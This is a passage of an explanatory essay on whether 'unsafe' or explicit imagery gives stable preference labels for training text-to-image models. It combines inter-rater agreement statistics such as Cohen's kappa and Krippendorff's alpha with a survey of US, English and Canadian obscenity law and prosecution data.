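# Is harmful or explicit imagery a stable target for preference labels?

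## What would make "unsafe image" a stable label, and how is agreement measured?

Text-to-image models, which generate pictures from written prompts, can produce pornography or gore, so developers train them to avoid unsafe pictures, often by having people mark which outputs are acceptable. The more people disagree about what is acceptable, the more labelers this requires. In *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2023) used two people, one to label the images and one to double-check, because they saw only "relatively minor variations in human judgments about image safety". For a separate task, judging which picture better matched its prompt, they used sixteen. They give no measurement to support their remark about safety, but it is an empirical claim, and obscenity law, studies of raters and the record of online platforms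 all bear on it.

Most text-to-image models of recent years are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove a little of it at each of many steps, with the prompt guiding every step, until a picture emerges. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift to multimodal large language models, which read language and generate images within one system and so follow abstract or indirect prompts much better. Neither design includes a definition of an unsafe picture. The model has learned which pictures go with which words, and a developer who wants to exclude some pictures has to specify which ones.

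A preference label records a person's judgment that one output is better than another, or that one is acceptable and the other is not. In the simplest arrangement, the model makes two pictures from one prompt and a rater, anyone who labels images, picks the better one. A rater who only tags bad pictures also produces preference labels if the developer counts every untagged picture as better than every tagged one. Yang and colleagues state this rule for pictures of deformed figures, and they collected their "unsafe" tags with the same tool.

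Developers commonly use preference labels to train an image model in one of two ways. They can fit a reward model, which predicts what raters will prefer, and then adjust the image model until its pictures score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the image model directly. For each labelled pair, it makes the preferred picture somewhat more probable and the rejected one somewhat less, measured against a reference copy of the model. Raters judge only the finished picture, so in the version that Yang and colleagues built for diffusion models, one verdict counts for or against every denoising step that produced the picture. With either method, the training data record the rater's choice but not whether the rater disliked the nudity, the pose or the lighting.

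### Four kinds of stability

Stability between raters means that two people who see the same image on the same afternoon, under the same instructions, give it the same label. For example, they would agree on whether a photograph of a nude woman is unsafe. The remark about "minor variations" most directly concerns this kind of stability.

Raters from the same community can agree on which images are unsafe even when the label varies between communities. In each of two towns, raters may label almost every picture the same way as each other, but the two towns may draw the line in quite different places. A developer who hires raters from only one town won't see that difference.

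A label is stable over time if the same rater would give it again a month later and if changing social norms would not alter it over decades. Either kind of change can affect a label that is collected once and used for years.

Whether people find an image acceptable also depends on context. The same nude may appear in a clinic's leaflet on breast examination, on a museum wall or in an advertisement for car tyres, and plenty of people who accept the leaflet would object to the advertisement. Generated images make this problem worse because the rater sees the picture on a labelling screen, without a setting, and the person who typed the prompt may use it anywhere. The rater has to imagine a setting, and two raters may imagine different ones.

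Methodologists use "stability" more narrowly. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, reserves it for one person's consistency in labelling the same material twice, and treats it as the weakest evidence that data are reliable. Replicability, the agreement of different people who work independently from the same instructions, is stronger evidence. Accuracy, the match with a trusted standard, is stronger still, but such standards are seldom available. For image safety, it is hard to say what the trusted standard would be. It could be a statute, a company's policy or public opinion, and these may differ.

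So a developer who has two people label one batch on one occasion has tested only replicability between those two people. A high score doesn't show whether the labels would hold in the other town, in the next decade or for the tyre advertisement.

### What the label records, and whether it is the right thing

A label such as "exposed genitals" describes what an image shows, so raters who disagree can check the image again, while "harmful", "offensive" and "unsafe" record a judgement. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) draw this distinction between descriptive and normative labels in *Judging facts, judging norms*. In their experiments, raters were more willing to report a feature than to say that the rule against it had been broken. The researchers left features such as "sexually provocative" out of the study's mock dress code because they wanted only features that a rater could plausibly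 treat as factual. The features they used still left room for opinion, because raters had to decide how large a "large" dog is, or how short a short skirt is. Balagopalan and colleagues also note that raters may interpret "high skin exposure" differently depending on whether they have in mind an office or an evening with friends.

"Explicit" and "unsafe" are different labels, though people often use them interchangeably. An explicit image shows nudity or sexual acts, whether or not anyone objects. An unsafe image is one that should not be produced or shown according to a particular rater, policy or law, so the label means little unless that standard is specified. Researchers who build safeguards sometimes acknowledge this. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Concepts Lie Within?*, call risky content "an operational concept" which whoever deploys the model defines by policy, and they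 deny that it has a universal definition. Their own targets include imitation of protected artists' styles. Leng and colleagues count sexually explicit, violent, disturbing, hate-related and political content as unsafe. A rater who doesn't object to political cartoons would not produce that list independently, and few people would put an imitation of a living painter's style in the same category as gore.

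Labels are reliable if repeating the work gives the same result, and valid if they capture what they are supposed to capture. *SPHERE* (2025), a guide to evaluating systems that people use together with AI, states, "Measures can be reliable but still not be valid." Suppose a policy tells raters to mark a picture as unsafe only if it shows a female nipple. Raters would agree almost perfectly. But if the aim was to keep out harmful pictures, their labels would not be valid, because they would mark a clinic leaflet that shows one and pass a picture of a clothed woman being humiliated.

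Validity is harder to check than reliability because abstract concepts have no directly observable, universally accepted labels to compare with. *Position* (2025) makes this point and treats the evaluation of generative AI as a problem of social-science measurement. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes the usual result as a proxy of a proxy, in which researchers reduce an abstract idea of safety to prompts or scenarios, then reduce those to outputs and scores. Similarly, for images, researchers define harm in a written policy, raters label images according to that policy, and researchers combine thousands of those labels into a percentage called the safety rate.

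A developer can nearly always make labels more reliable by narrowing the instructions, as the nipple rule does, but the labels may become less valid. Low agreement is also ambiguous. In *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, Hayes and Krippendorff (2007) ask whether data reflect properties of the material that others could agree on, or only irreproducible quirks of the people who recorded them. That question suits descriptive labels, where disagreement is mostly error. With evaluative labels, people may also disagree because they hold different views, in which case a set of labels without disagreement would misreport those views. No coefficient of agreement can distinguish error from a difference in views.

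### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of images that two raters label the same way. It overstates reliability when one label is much more common than the other. If nearly every image in a batch is innocuous, two people who nearly always click "safe" without looking will agree on nearly every image. Hayes and Krippendorff object that 0% does not mark the absence of reliability, because independent raters would hardly ever disagree on every image. A figure between 0% and 100% therefore has no clear interpretation.

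Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement expected if each rater kept their usual share of "unsafe" verdicts but assigned them at random. Kappa's numerator is the agreement raters achieved beyond chance, and its denominator is the agreement beyond chance that perfectly agreeing raters would have achieved (Moons and Vandervieren, 2025, *Measuring agreement among several raters*). Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative when raters agree less often than expected by chance.

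Suppose two raters label 1,000 images. Both label 20 "unsafe" and 920 "safe", and each labels another 30 "unsafe" that the other labels "safe". They agree on 940 images, or 94%. Each rater has labeled 50 images, or 5%, "unsafe". Two raters labeling at random at that rate would both say "unsafe" on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of images and both say "safe" on 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%. Chance agreement is therefore 90.5%, and kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37.

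If the 60 disputed images stay the same but the rest are changed so that each rater calls half the batch unsafe, agreement is still 94%. Chance agreement drops to 50%, and kappa rises to 0.88.

| | Few unsafe images | Half unsafe | One strict rater, one lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say unsafe | 20 | 470 | 20 |
| First rater alone says unsafe | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Second rater alone says unsafe | 30 | 30 | 0 |
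| Both say safe | 920 | 470 | 920 |
| Percent agreement | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| Chance agreement (for kappa) | 90.5% | 50% | 90.3% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.37 |

The first column shows what statisticians call the kappa paradox, in which agreement is high but kappa is low. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, it arises when most items fall into one category, either because most items really belong there or because at least one rater strongly favors one answer. The low kappa here reflects real disagreement, although some people take the paradox as evidence that kappa is defective. At least one rater flagged 80 images, but both flagged only 20 of them. When the first rater called an image unsafe, the second agreed 40% of the time, compared with 94% in the half-and-half batch. Safety training depends on these flagged images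 because they are the ones the model learns to avoid. The 920 images that neither rater flagged raise percent agreement but provide little information about where the line between safe and unsafe falls.

Published figures show the same effect on a smaller scale. Leng and colleagues had two raters label generated pictures for several purposes. The raters agreed 95.6% of the time on the apparent gender of the people depicted (kappa 0.776) and 89.6% of the time on whether a picture was damaged (kappa 0.719). These figures imply a chance agreement of about 80% for gender and 63% for damage. The raters disagreed more than twice as often about damage (10.4%) as about gender (4.4%), but as a share of the disagreement expected by chance, the two tasks are much closer, at about 28% for damage and 22% for gender. The study's raters also labeled 400 pictures safe or unsafe, with a kappa of 0.786, but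 the list of reliability figures includes no percentage agreement for this task. That kappa would mean about 43 disagreements if both raters called half of the pictures unsafe, but only about 15 if both called a tenth unsafe.

The mix of images also depends on the model that makes them. In a test with 50 crude prompts from the message board 4chan, Leng and colleagues found that one diffusion model, SD3.5 Large, returned garbled or meaningless pictures 80% of the time, and that an automatic filter passed nearly all of these as safe. Janus Pro, a multimodal language model, returned no garbled pictures for the same prompts. Two raters could apply the same standard to both models' images and get a very different kappa for each.

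Cohen's kappa has a subtler fault, shown in the last column of the table. There the first rater is strict and flags 80 images, while the second is lenient and flags only 20 of those 80. They disagree on 60 images, as before, but now the first rater is the one who flags the image every time, and kappa is slightly higher. Hayes and Krippendorff object that because kappa uses each rater's own habits as the baseline, it penalises raters whose overall shares of each verdict match and lets systematic disagreement inflate the score. This matters for image safety because a model trained on the strict rater's labels would learn to avoid four times as many of these images as one trained on the lenient rater's, and kappa does not reflect this difference.

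Cohen's kappa also works for only two raters. Fleiss' kappa allows any fixed number by counting the pairs of raters who agree. If three of five raters call an image unsafe and two call it safe, four of the ten possible pairs agree (three on "unsafe" and one on "safe"), so agreement on that image is 0.4. The average over all images is the observed agreement, and the pooled share of each verdict gives the chance agreement. Both then go into the same formula as Cohen's. Moons and Vandervieren point out that both measures require each rater to put each item in exactly one category, which is awkward for a picture that is both sexual and violent.

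Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance). Like kappa, it is 1 for perfect reliability and 0 for none. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives a small example in which two people give yes-or-no verdicts on ten items and agree on six, but alpha is only 0.095. Alpha pools everyone's verdicts to calculate chance disagreement, so the strict and lenient pair don't score higher because they differ in how often they call images unsafe. It accepts any number of raters and allows missing ratings as long as at least two people have rated an image, which suits crowdsourced work where nobody sees the whole batch. When no ratings are missing, alpha is close to Fleiss' kappa. *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* explains that the two differ in whether the chance calculation uses the actual sample size or treats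 the sample as infinite.

Alpha can also count near misses as smaller disagreements. Hayes and Krippendorff report on five people who rated newspaper articles on a four-point scale. Alpha is 0.76 when the ratings are treated as a ranking, so that neighbouring scores count as a small disagreement, but 0.48 when they are treated as four unrelated categories. A study that grades images as "safe", "borderline" or "unsafe" can therefore produce two quite different reliability figures from the same answers.

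There is also no settled view of what counts as a good score. In 1977, Landis and Koch proposed a scale, based on little more than their own opinion, in which 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". Using this scale, Leng and colleagues describe their 0.786 as substantial. Hayes and Krippendorff call their 0.76 "a modest degree of reliability" and warn that it would be a serious problem for a project that needs 0.80.

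Instructions and the choice of raters can change measured agreement as much as the mix of images does. Krippendorff asks that raters work independently, using only identical written instructions, and that there be enough of them to reflect the diversity of the people who will rely on the data; "Two coders may not suffice." Recruiting close acquaintances, training raters without documenting the training, and settling doubtful cases by consensus all raise agreement without making the labels easier for strangers to reproduce. The two raters in the study by Leng and colleagues both held a master's degree or higher in computing or a related field, and both had evaluated unsafe images before. Their kappa is good evidence about people like them but weak evidence about parents, nurses or art teachers, and even a kappa of 0.95 would not change that. Having a second person check the first person's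 labels, as Yang and colleagues did, gives weaker evidence still if the checker can see those labels, because the two judgments are then not independent.

### Why an average is more reliable than any of its raters

Many datasets use the average of several ratings, and the reliability of that average is higher than the reliability of a single rating. The reason is simple. Each rating combines something that the raters have in common about the image with something peculiar to the individual, be it a quirk of taste or a slip of the mouse. The peculiarities run in different directions and partly cancel when one takes an average. The common part does not cancel. If r is the reliability of one rating, the average of k ratings has reliability

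k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, applied this kind of analysis to a well-known set of 353 word pairs that 13 people had scored for similarity of meaning. Reliability was 0.59 for one person's scores and 0.95 for the average of all 13. When they repeated the scoring twice with new raters and compared the two sets, the results were similar, at 0.574 for single ratings and 0.940 for averages.

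If the 0.37 for image safety in the table's first column is the reliability of a single rating, and the label is the share of raters who say "unsafe", the label's reliability would be about 0.54 with two raters, 0.75 with five and 0.88 with thirteen. These figures are rough. The formula holds for averages, but many safety datasets settle their labels by majority vote on yes-or-no questions, and Wong and Paritosh knew of no equivalent formula for those votes.

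Both numbers should be published, as Wong and Paritosh urge, because they measure different things. The single-rater figure shows how far people agree. The averaged figure shows how closely a second panel, recruited in the same way, would reproduce the first panel's result, and it can be high even when the panel members disagree. Suppose half of a large pool of raters always call a topless sunbather unsafe and the other half never do. Large panels drawn from that pool will consistently return a score near one half, even though no rater holds an intermediate view.

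## Do American courts treat obscenity as one fixed category?

American courts do not treat obscenity as one fixed category, and they have argued since the 1950s about who decides what is obscene and whether the decision has to be the same everywhere. They use one national definition, but two of its three parts depend on community standards, so a film can be obscene in one county and legal in the next. The First Amendment protects photographs and films as speech, but it does not protect obscenity, so a state may punish people for selling obscene pictures. But the category is narrow. An image can be explicit without being obscene, because nudity alone is never enough.

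### From *Roth* to *Miller*

The modern definition goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Roth v. United States* (1957). A jury had convicted Samuel Roth, a New York seller of books and magazines, of mailing an obscene book and obscene circulars. Some American courts had followed an English rule of 1868, the Hicklin test, which let a court condemn a whole work for the effect of one passage on particularly susceptible people. The justices rejected that rule and approved a test under which a work is obscene if its dominant theme, taken as a whole, appeals to the prurient interest of the average person, judged by contemporary community standards. State laws of the period defined "prurient" as a shameful or morbid interest in nudity, sex or excretion.

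The defense argued that words such as "obscene" and "indecent" do not "mean the same thing to all people, all the time, everywhere". Nearly the same doubt applies to "unsafe" as a label. The Supreme Court agreed that the words are imprecise, but said that the Constitution does not require impossible standards and that a few hard cases near the line do not make a criminal law too vague to enforce.

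In *Jacobellis v. Ohio* (1964), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether a French film, *Les Amants*, was obscene. The film is about a wife who leaves her family for another man. Three Ohio judges had convicted a cinema manager for showing it, mainly because of one love scene near the end, though it had been shown in about 100 of the larger American cities, including two others in Ohio. The justices reversed the conviction by six votes to three, but no opinion had the support of more than two of them. Brennan and Goldberg thought the film was not obscene by a national standard. Black and Douglas thought the state could not punish anyone for showing any film. Stewart thought states could punish only "hard-core pornography". He did not try to define it, but wrote "I know it when I see it" and concluded that this film was not hard-core pornography.

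Stewart's line, usually quoted as a joke about vagueness, is also an empirical claim that a person can sort pictures reliably without being able to state the rule. One judge's confidence doesn't establish that others would sort them the same way, and three of his colleagues would have upheld the conviction in this case. Harlan, one of the three, wrote that the outcome depends on how the material "happens to strike the minds of jurors or judges".

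For some years the Court could agree on results but not on reasons. Kent Curtis, a legal scholar, counted 55 separate opinions in 13 obscenity cases between 1957 and 1968. In 1967 the justices began reversing convictions without explanation whenever at least five of them, each applying a personal test, found the material protected. They disposed of 31 cases this way.

In *Miller v. California* (1973), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court finally agreed on a definition of obscenity. Marvin Miller had mailed unsolicited brochures advertising illustrated sex books. The justices voted five to four for a test with three parts, all of which the prosecution must prove.

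| Part of the Miller test | Whose standard applies | Can the answer differ between places? |
|---|---|---|
| The work, taken as a whole, appeals to a prurient interest in sex | The average person applying community standards | Yes |
| It shows sexual conduct, specifically defined by state law, in a patently offensive way | The statute defines the conduct; the community judges its offensiveness | Yes, within constitutional limits |
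| The work, taken as a whole, lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value | A reasonable person | No |

The list of sexual acts in the second part of the test works like a descriptive label, because a juror can check whether the picture shows one of them, while "patently offensive" is evaluative. The test requires both, so a state can't punish someone for a picture merely because it offends local people or merely because it shows intercourse.

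In *Miller*, Chief Justice Burger wrote for the Supreme Court that the evaluative parts of the test could be local because the country was "simply too big and too diverse" for one formula. He added that the First Amendment did not require the people of Maine or Mississippi to accept public displays that Las Vegas or New York tolerated. He also accepted that two juries may reach different conclusions about the same material, as they may under any criminal law. The Court therefore did not require what the previous section calls replicability between panels.

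The third part was unclear until *Pope v. Illinois* (1987), when the justices held that jurors should ask whether a reasonable person would find serious value in the work, not whether an ordinary member of their community would. They reasoned that a work's value does not depend on the local majority's approval. Reasonable people also disagree about art, so a uniform standard does not guarantee uniform answers, but it does prevent a prosecutor from arguing that a work is worthless because most of the community thinks so.

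### How much is left to jurors

In *Hamling v. United States* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court held that jurors may judge their community's standards from their own knowledge of what the average person in their area thinks, just as they do when they decide what a "reasonable" person would have done. Nobody has to prove the standard with a survey. William Hamling and others had published an illustrated edition of a presidential commission's report on pornography and advertised it by mailing a single-sheet brochure to about 55,000 people. One side carried a collage of photographs from the book. The jury convicted the defendants over the brochure but could not agree about the book.

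The Supreme Court saw no problem with this because verdicts do not have to be consistent. The record does not show what divided the jurors, but context may have mattered. The photographs accompanied the text of an official report in the book, but little more than an order form and a sales pitch in the brochure. If context explains the deadlock, the jurors were judging how the photographs were used, and a label attached to each photograph alone would have missed what they disagreed about.

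Hamling's lawyers also complained that the court had drawn its jurors from a list almost four years old, which left out the youngest adults. The justices rejected the complaint because the defense had not shown discriminatory exclusion of a protected group. That ruling was about legal fairness, and a jury without young adults could still misjudge the average person's views if attitudes differ enough by age.

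Four years later, in *Pinkus v. United States*, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that jurors should not count children as part of the community. The trial judge had told them to include children, which the Court thought could lead a conscientious jury to "a much lower 'average'" than if it considered only adults. Yet in 1957 the same Court had approved an instruction in Roth's trial to consider the whole community, "men, women and children". The justices in *Pinkus* still let jurors count unusually sensitive adults, and they acknowledged that a judge can only tell jurors to set aside their private views. So the verdict on the same picture in the same town can depend on whom the jurors imagine as the average person.

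In *Smith v. United States* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a legislature may limit what counts as obscenity but cannot declare what a community's standards are, just as it could not define "reasonableness". The defendant had mailed sexual material within Iowa, where state law at the time did not forbid distributing it to adults. A federal jury could still convict him based on its own understanding of what Iowans accepted.

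Judges limit what a jury can find obscene. A jury in Albany, Georgia, convicted a cinema manager for showing *Carnal Knowledge*, a film that many critics had put among the ten best of 1971 and that had already played in 29 Georgia towns. Georgia's highest court upheld the conviction on a divided vote. The state argued that the jury's finding should stand because some evidence supported it, but all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court voted to reverse in *Jenkins v. Georgia* (1974). The majority had watched the film and pointed out that the camera does not focus on the actors' bodies during sex and never shows their genitals. They wrote that jurors do not have "unbridled discretion" and that no court could uphold a conviction for a picture of a bare midriff, even if every juror agreed on it.

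*Jenkins* shows that jurors can agree on a verdict and still misapply the category they were given. The justices corrected the verdict by checking descriptive facts about the film. They gave much less guidance on how a jury should judge material that does show genitals or intercourse, which is where local standards matter. The same opinion allows a judge to tell jurors to apply "community standards" without saying which community, so one juror may have a neighborhood in mind while another is thinking of the whole state.

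### A local test on a national network

Brennan argued in *Jacobellis* (1964) that local standards could let the strictest community control what everyone sees. If one town's courts condemned a film, distributors would hesitate to show it in other towns where it might be legal, because they would risk prison to find out. Burger replied in *Miller* that a national standard also suppresses speech. If it is stricter than New York's standard, New Yorkers lose films that their own community accepts.

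Both arguments are sound, and which matters more depends on whether a distributor can treat places differently. A cinema chain can choose to show a film in Manhattan but not in Mississippi, so local standards let each place have roughly what it tolerates, and Burger is right that a single standard would satisfy fewer people. A publisher with one website for the whole country has to choose one version. If any county can prosecute, the safe version is the one the strictest county would accept.

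The Supreme Court faced this problem in *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2002). Congress had made it a crime to post commercial material on the web that was harmful to minors, as defined by a version of the Miller test. An appeals court had blocked the law because web publishers could not control where people read their pages. The Supreme Court held, eight to one, that relying on community standards did not by itself make the law unconstitutional, though the law never took effect. The justices in the majority disagreed about why. Thomas, writing in part for only three justices, thought that people who send material into a community can be expected to respect its standards, whatever the medium. O'Connor and Breyer each favored a national standard for the internet. Kennedy, joined by Souter and Ginsburg, considered the variation between communities a serious problem but wanted the lower court to work out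 first how much speech the law covered. Stevens, dissenting, argued that community standards had first served to protect speech but would suppress it online.

Lower courts have since drawn two different rules from these opinions. In *United States v. Kilbride* (2009), a case about pornographic spam, the appeals court for the western states combined the separate opinions in *Ashcroft* and concluded that jurors should apply a national standard to obscenity sent by email or posted online. In *United States v. Little* (2010), the appeals court that covers Florida declined to follow *Kilbride* and kept the local standard. Paul Little was a California pornographer whose company sold videos online, and federal prosecutors tried him in Tampa after postal inspectors there ordered some. The Supreme Court has not resolved the split.

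A national standard may achieve less than it seems to promise. It would change the question put to jurors, but they would still come from Tampa or Phoenix, and most people know their neighbors' views better than those of a country of more than 300 million. Chief Justice Warren doubted in *Jacobellis* that anyone could prove what the national standard was. In *Hamling*, the trial judge had told the jury to consider the nation as a whole, and the justices let the convictions stand because they saw no probability that those words had materially affected the deliberations. If they were right, the wording makes less difference than the choice of jurors. Prosecutors seem to have believed this, because during the 1980s and early 1990s they brought cases in places such as Broken Arrow, Oklahoma, expecting stricter jurors.

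The doctrine's defenders can answer much of the criticism by arguing that a legal question can be fixed while its answers vary. In negligence law, "Did the driver take reasonable care?" has one meaning across the country, though a careful speed differs between a village street and a highway. On this view, *Miller* sets the same test everywhere and only the facts about communities differ. Burger called prurience and offensiveness "essentially questions of fact" for that reason.

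The comparison with negligence is imperfect because a defendant in an obscenity case has to predict other people's disapproval before a jury has ruled, whereas the local facts in a negligence case are about roads and traffic, which an outsider could learn. Brennan, who wrote the opinion in *Roth*, came to think by 1973 that no wording could separate obscene from protected material clearly enough to give people fair warning. In *Jenkins* a year later, he observed that nobody could know whether a film was obscene until the Supreme Court had watched it. The majority's answer was to limit obscenity to "hard core" sexual conduct. That limit gives fair warning to the makers of ordinary films, but it helps producers of hard-core material very little, because their work already meets the descriptive part of the test and its status depends entirely on the evaluative parts.

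### Obscene for whom?

The same picture can also have two legal statuses in one place, depending on the viewer's age. In *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld, 6–3, a Texas law that requires commercial websites to check that visitors are at least 18 if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors. A site that violates the law can owe up to $10,000 a day, and up to $250,000 more if minors gain access. At least 21 other states had similar laws.

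Texas defines the material by adapting each part of the Miller test to minors. It must appeal to the prurient interest "with respect to minors", be patently offensive with respect to them, and lack serious value for them. Adults keep their right to see pictures that are obscene only for minors, but they may have to prove their age first. Neither the majority nor the dissent treated the category as the same for everyone. *Supreme Court Ruling Shifts Ground on Online Age Verification and Free Speech*, published by Tech Policy Press, reports that the dissent was mainly about whether Texas could protect children with less interference with adults.

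The parties disagreed about whether the law covers only what is obscene for all minors, including 17-year-olds, or anything that is obscene for some minor, even a toddler. An evaluative label needs an imagined viewer, and the Supreme Court upheld the law without deciding who that viewer is. It did doubt that one can speak sensibly of a small child's prurient interest, and suggested that any reading might have to take an adolescent's perspective.

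Some politicians want to remove community standards from the definition of obscenity. Senator Mike Lee and Representative Mary Miller introduced the Interstate Obscenity Definition Act in May 2025, after earlier versions had failed. The bill mentions neither community standards nor patent offensiveness. Material would be obscene if, taken as a whole, it appeals to a prurient interest, shows sexual acts with the objective intent to arouse, and lacks serious value. The bill will lapse unless both houses pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027. If it became law, courts would have to reconcile it with *Jenkins*, which treats the limit to patently offensive hard-core conduct as a constitutional requirement. Dropping community standards would not produce a fixed category, because someone would still have to decide which interests in sex are shameful.

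### What prosecutors have charged since 2015

Jennifer Kinsley, a law professor and a judge on an Ohio appeals court, collected the past decade's obscenity cases in *The Myth Revisited* (2026). For federal cases, she used the Justice Department's counts under each obscenity statute, which run to 2023. No such database exists for the states, so she searched legal databases and publications and asked defense lawyers what she had missed. She left out state cases about obscenity that depicted minors or was distributed to them, because different legal standards apply.

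The federal figures total about 84 charges in nine years, 54 of them under a statute against the business of selling obscenity. By an earlier count, there were 309 federal indictments from 1996 to 2006. Kinsley concludes that federal prosecutions over pornography made by and for adults have vanished, and that the remaining cases all involve children, usually alongside child pornography charges. Her evidence is less complete for the 54 charges under the selling statute, because she says only that prosecutors "often" bring them in cases involving children.

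Kinsley lists 16 state cases, compared with 25 in her earlier study of 2000 to 2015. She reads this as a slight decline, but the earlier period was 1.5 times as long, so the yearly rate has hardly changed unless two cases about whether someone had violated probation are left out. Indiana and Pennsylvania had four cases each, North Carolina had three, and Alabama, Mississippi, Arkansas, Tennessee and South Carolina had none. Another estimate found that about 90% of state and local cases before 2004 came from Republican-leaning or politically divided states. Kinsley infers that enforcement has moved north and into cities. However, 16 cases are too few to support much of a conclusion about geography, and three or four energetic prosecutors could account for the pattern.

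The change in what prosecutors charge is clearer. In earlier state cases, they mostly charged shops that sold pornography. In half of the recent ones, someone made or shared sexual pictures without the consent of the person shown, and in several others, someone forced such pictures on an unwilling viewer. Kinsley describes this as a move from community morality to the protection of individual victims. In one North Carolina case, a man had filmed his girlfriend with her consent and, after they separated, sent the videos to her employer. The jury convicted him of disseminating obscenity, though the Miller test does not mention consent. The harm that led to the prosecution came from who sent the videos to whom, and why, so someone who labeled them from their content alone could not have found it.

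Courts disagree even about whether they need to see an image to find it obscene. A Pennsylvania appeals court overturned an obscenity conviction because the defendant had deleted the photographs, so nobody could apply the test to them. A Massachusetts appeals court upheld the conviction of a man who had shown a barista a sexual video on his phone, although the prosecution never put the video in evidence. By my count, 5 of the 16 cases in Kinsley's appendix ended with a court rejecting or overturning the obscenity finding.

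Obscenity standards vary over time as well as by place. In 1962 Gerald Belfer pleaded guilty to mailing an obscene advertisement, and in 2018 he asked a federal court to erase the conviction because the advertisement would not count as obscene today. The court refused. It held that the relevant standards are those at the time of the charge, and it had no evidence that people in 1962 would have accepted the advertisement.

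Prosecutions are an indirect measure of what communities think. Kinsley suggests that prosecutors may have dropped cases about commercial pornography because the public now accepts it, or simply because convicting one seller is futile when the internet offers so much of the same material.

### Asking the residents

Daniel Linz, a communication researcher, and colleagues measured community standards more directly in studies of Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, published in 1991, and western Tennessee, published in 1995. Residents watched films charged in actual prosecutions or comparison films, then answered questions based on the legal test. In both places, they were more tolerant of the sexual films than the charges implied. The Tennessee study also included violent films, which obscenity law does not cover, and found that the law's focus on sex matched local opinion poorly.

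These studies are limited because researchers can't make a random sample of residents watch pornography, and those who agree may be more tolerant than those who refuse. Even so, the results cast doubt on the assumption in *Hamling* that jurors already know what the average person around them accepts. People rarely discuss with their neighbors what they watch in private, and they may hear more from those who object to pornography.

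### Is a jury like a small panel?

A jury resembles the small panels that label images for developers, because in both a few people decide for everyone else whether a picture is acceptable. But a jury is local by design, and its verdict punishes a particular defendant for a particular act. A developer may hire two people in one city and use their labels to train a model for users in a hundred countries. American law has no counterpart to that. The closest it comes is one county's jury judging a national website, and the courts have been divided over that since 2002.

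Jurors also get more help than raters do. They hear both sides, and often experts on local attitudes. In *Miller* the expert was a police officer who had surveyed the state and testified 26 times in the previous year. The judge tells jurors to consider the average person's reaction instead of their own. They see the work as a whole, discuss it, and convict only if the prosecution has proved every part of the test beyond reasonable doubt. If they convict wrongly, an appeals court can look at the material again, as happened with *Carnal Knowledge*. A rater usually has a screen, a short instruction and a few seconds, and no one appeals when a rater rejects a picture.

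Unlike jurors, panel members can label thousands of images independently, so a developer can measure how often they agree and can give the same images to a second panel. Jurors' final votes cannot be used to measure independent agreement because jurors influence one another during deliberation. Courts also almost never give two juries the same material under the same conditions, and prosecutors choose which material any jury sees. Case law therefore cannot be used to calculate a kappa for obscenity.

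American obscenity law bears on the remark by Yang and colleagues that judgments of image safety vary little. Obscenity covers only the most extreme sexual material. Judges exclude anything merely nude or suggestive, yet courts still expect juries to differ about the rest. "Unsafe" is a broader label without that limit, so a developer has less reason than a court to assume that two people's judgments will match everyone else's. Yang and colleagues' raters may still have agreed well on the pictures they saw, and most people might agree on most pictures.

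## Where do other countries' laws draw the line, and where do they converge?

American jurors all answer the same questions, though their answers may differ between counties. Courts in other countries often ask different questions to decide whether a picture is legal, such as whether it would corrupt its likely viewers, whether it risks harm to anyone, or whether the genitals are blurred. We can compare these tests by applying them to a sharp colour photograph of a man and a woman, both adults, having consensual sex. Their genitals are visible and nobody is hurt or humiliated. A text-to-image model could make a similar picture, and its developer would have to decide whether to count it as unsafe.

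### Corruption in England, harm in Canada

An English court convicted the bookseller Edmund Curll of obscenity in 1727 for publishing *Venus in the Cloister or The Nun in Her Smock*, according to Index on Censorship's *Free Speech and the Law Obscene Publications* (2020). The Hicklin test of 1868, which American courts later abandoned, made it a crime to publish anything that tended to "deprave and corrupt" people open to immoral influences who might get hold of it. The couple's photograph would almost certainly have failed this test, because a court needed only to suppose that a suggestible child might find it.

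The *Obscene Publications Act 1959* kept the phrase "deprave and corrupt" but changed whose corruption matters. Jurors now consider the people likely, in all the circumstances, to see the material, and they consider the work as a whole. Even if they find it obscene, the publisher can argue that publication served the public good, for example through the work's value to art or science. In 1960 a London jury acquitted Penguin Books over D. H. Lawrence's novel *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The judge had told the jurors to think of anyone who could buy the book for three shillings and sixpence, not only students reading it under guidance, so the book's price was relevant to whether it was obscene.

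Material can be "filthy" or "loathsome" without being obscene under this Act, according to *Obscene Publications*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales. Ormerod and Laird, in their criminal law textbook, discuss the related "aversion" argument, that a sufficiently revolting image may put viewers off what it shows. One person judging whether pictures are disgusting and another judging whether they are corrupting could therefore each be consistent and still give the same picture opposite labels.

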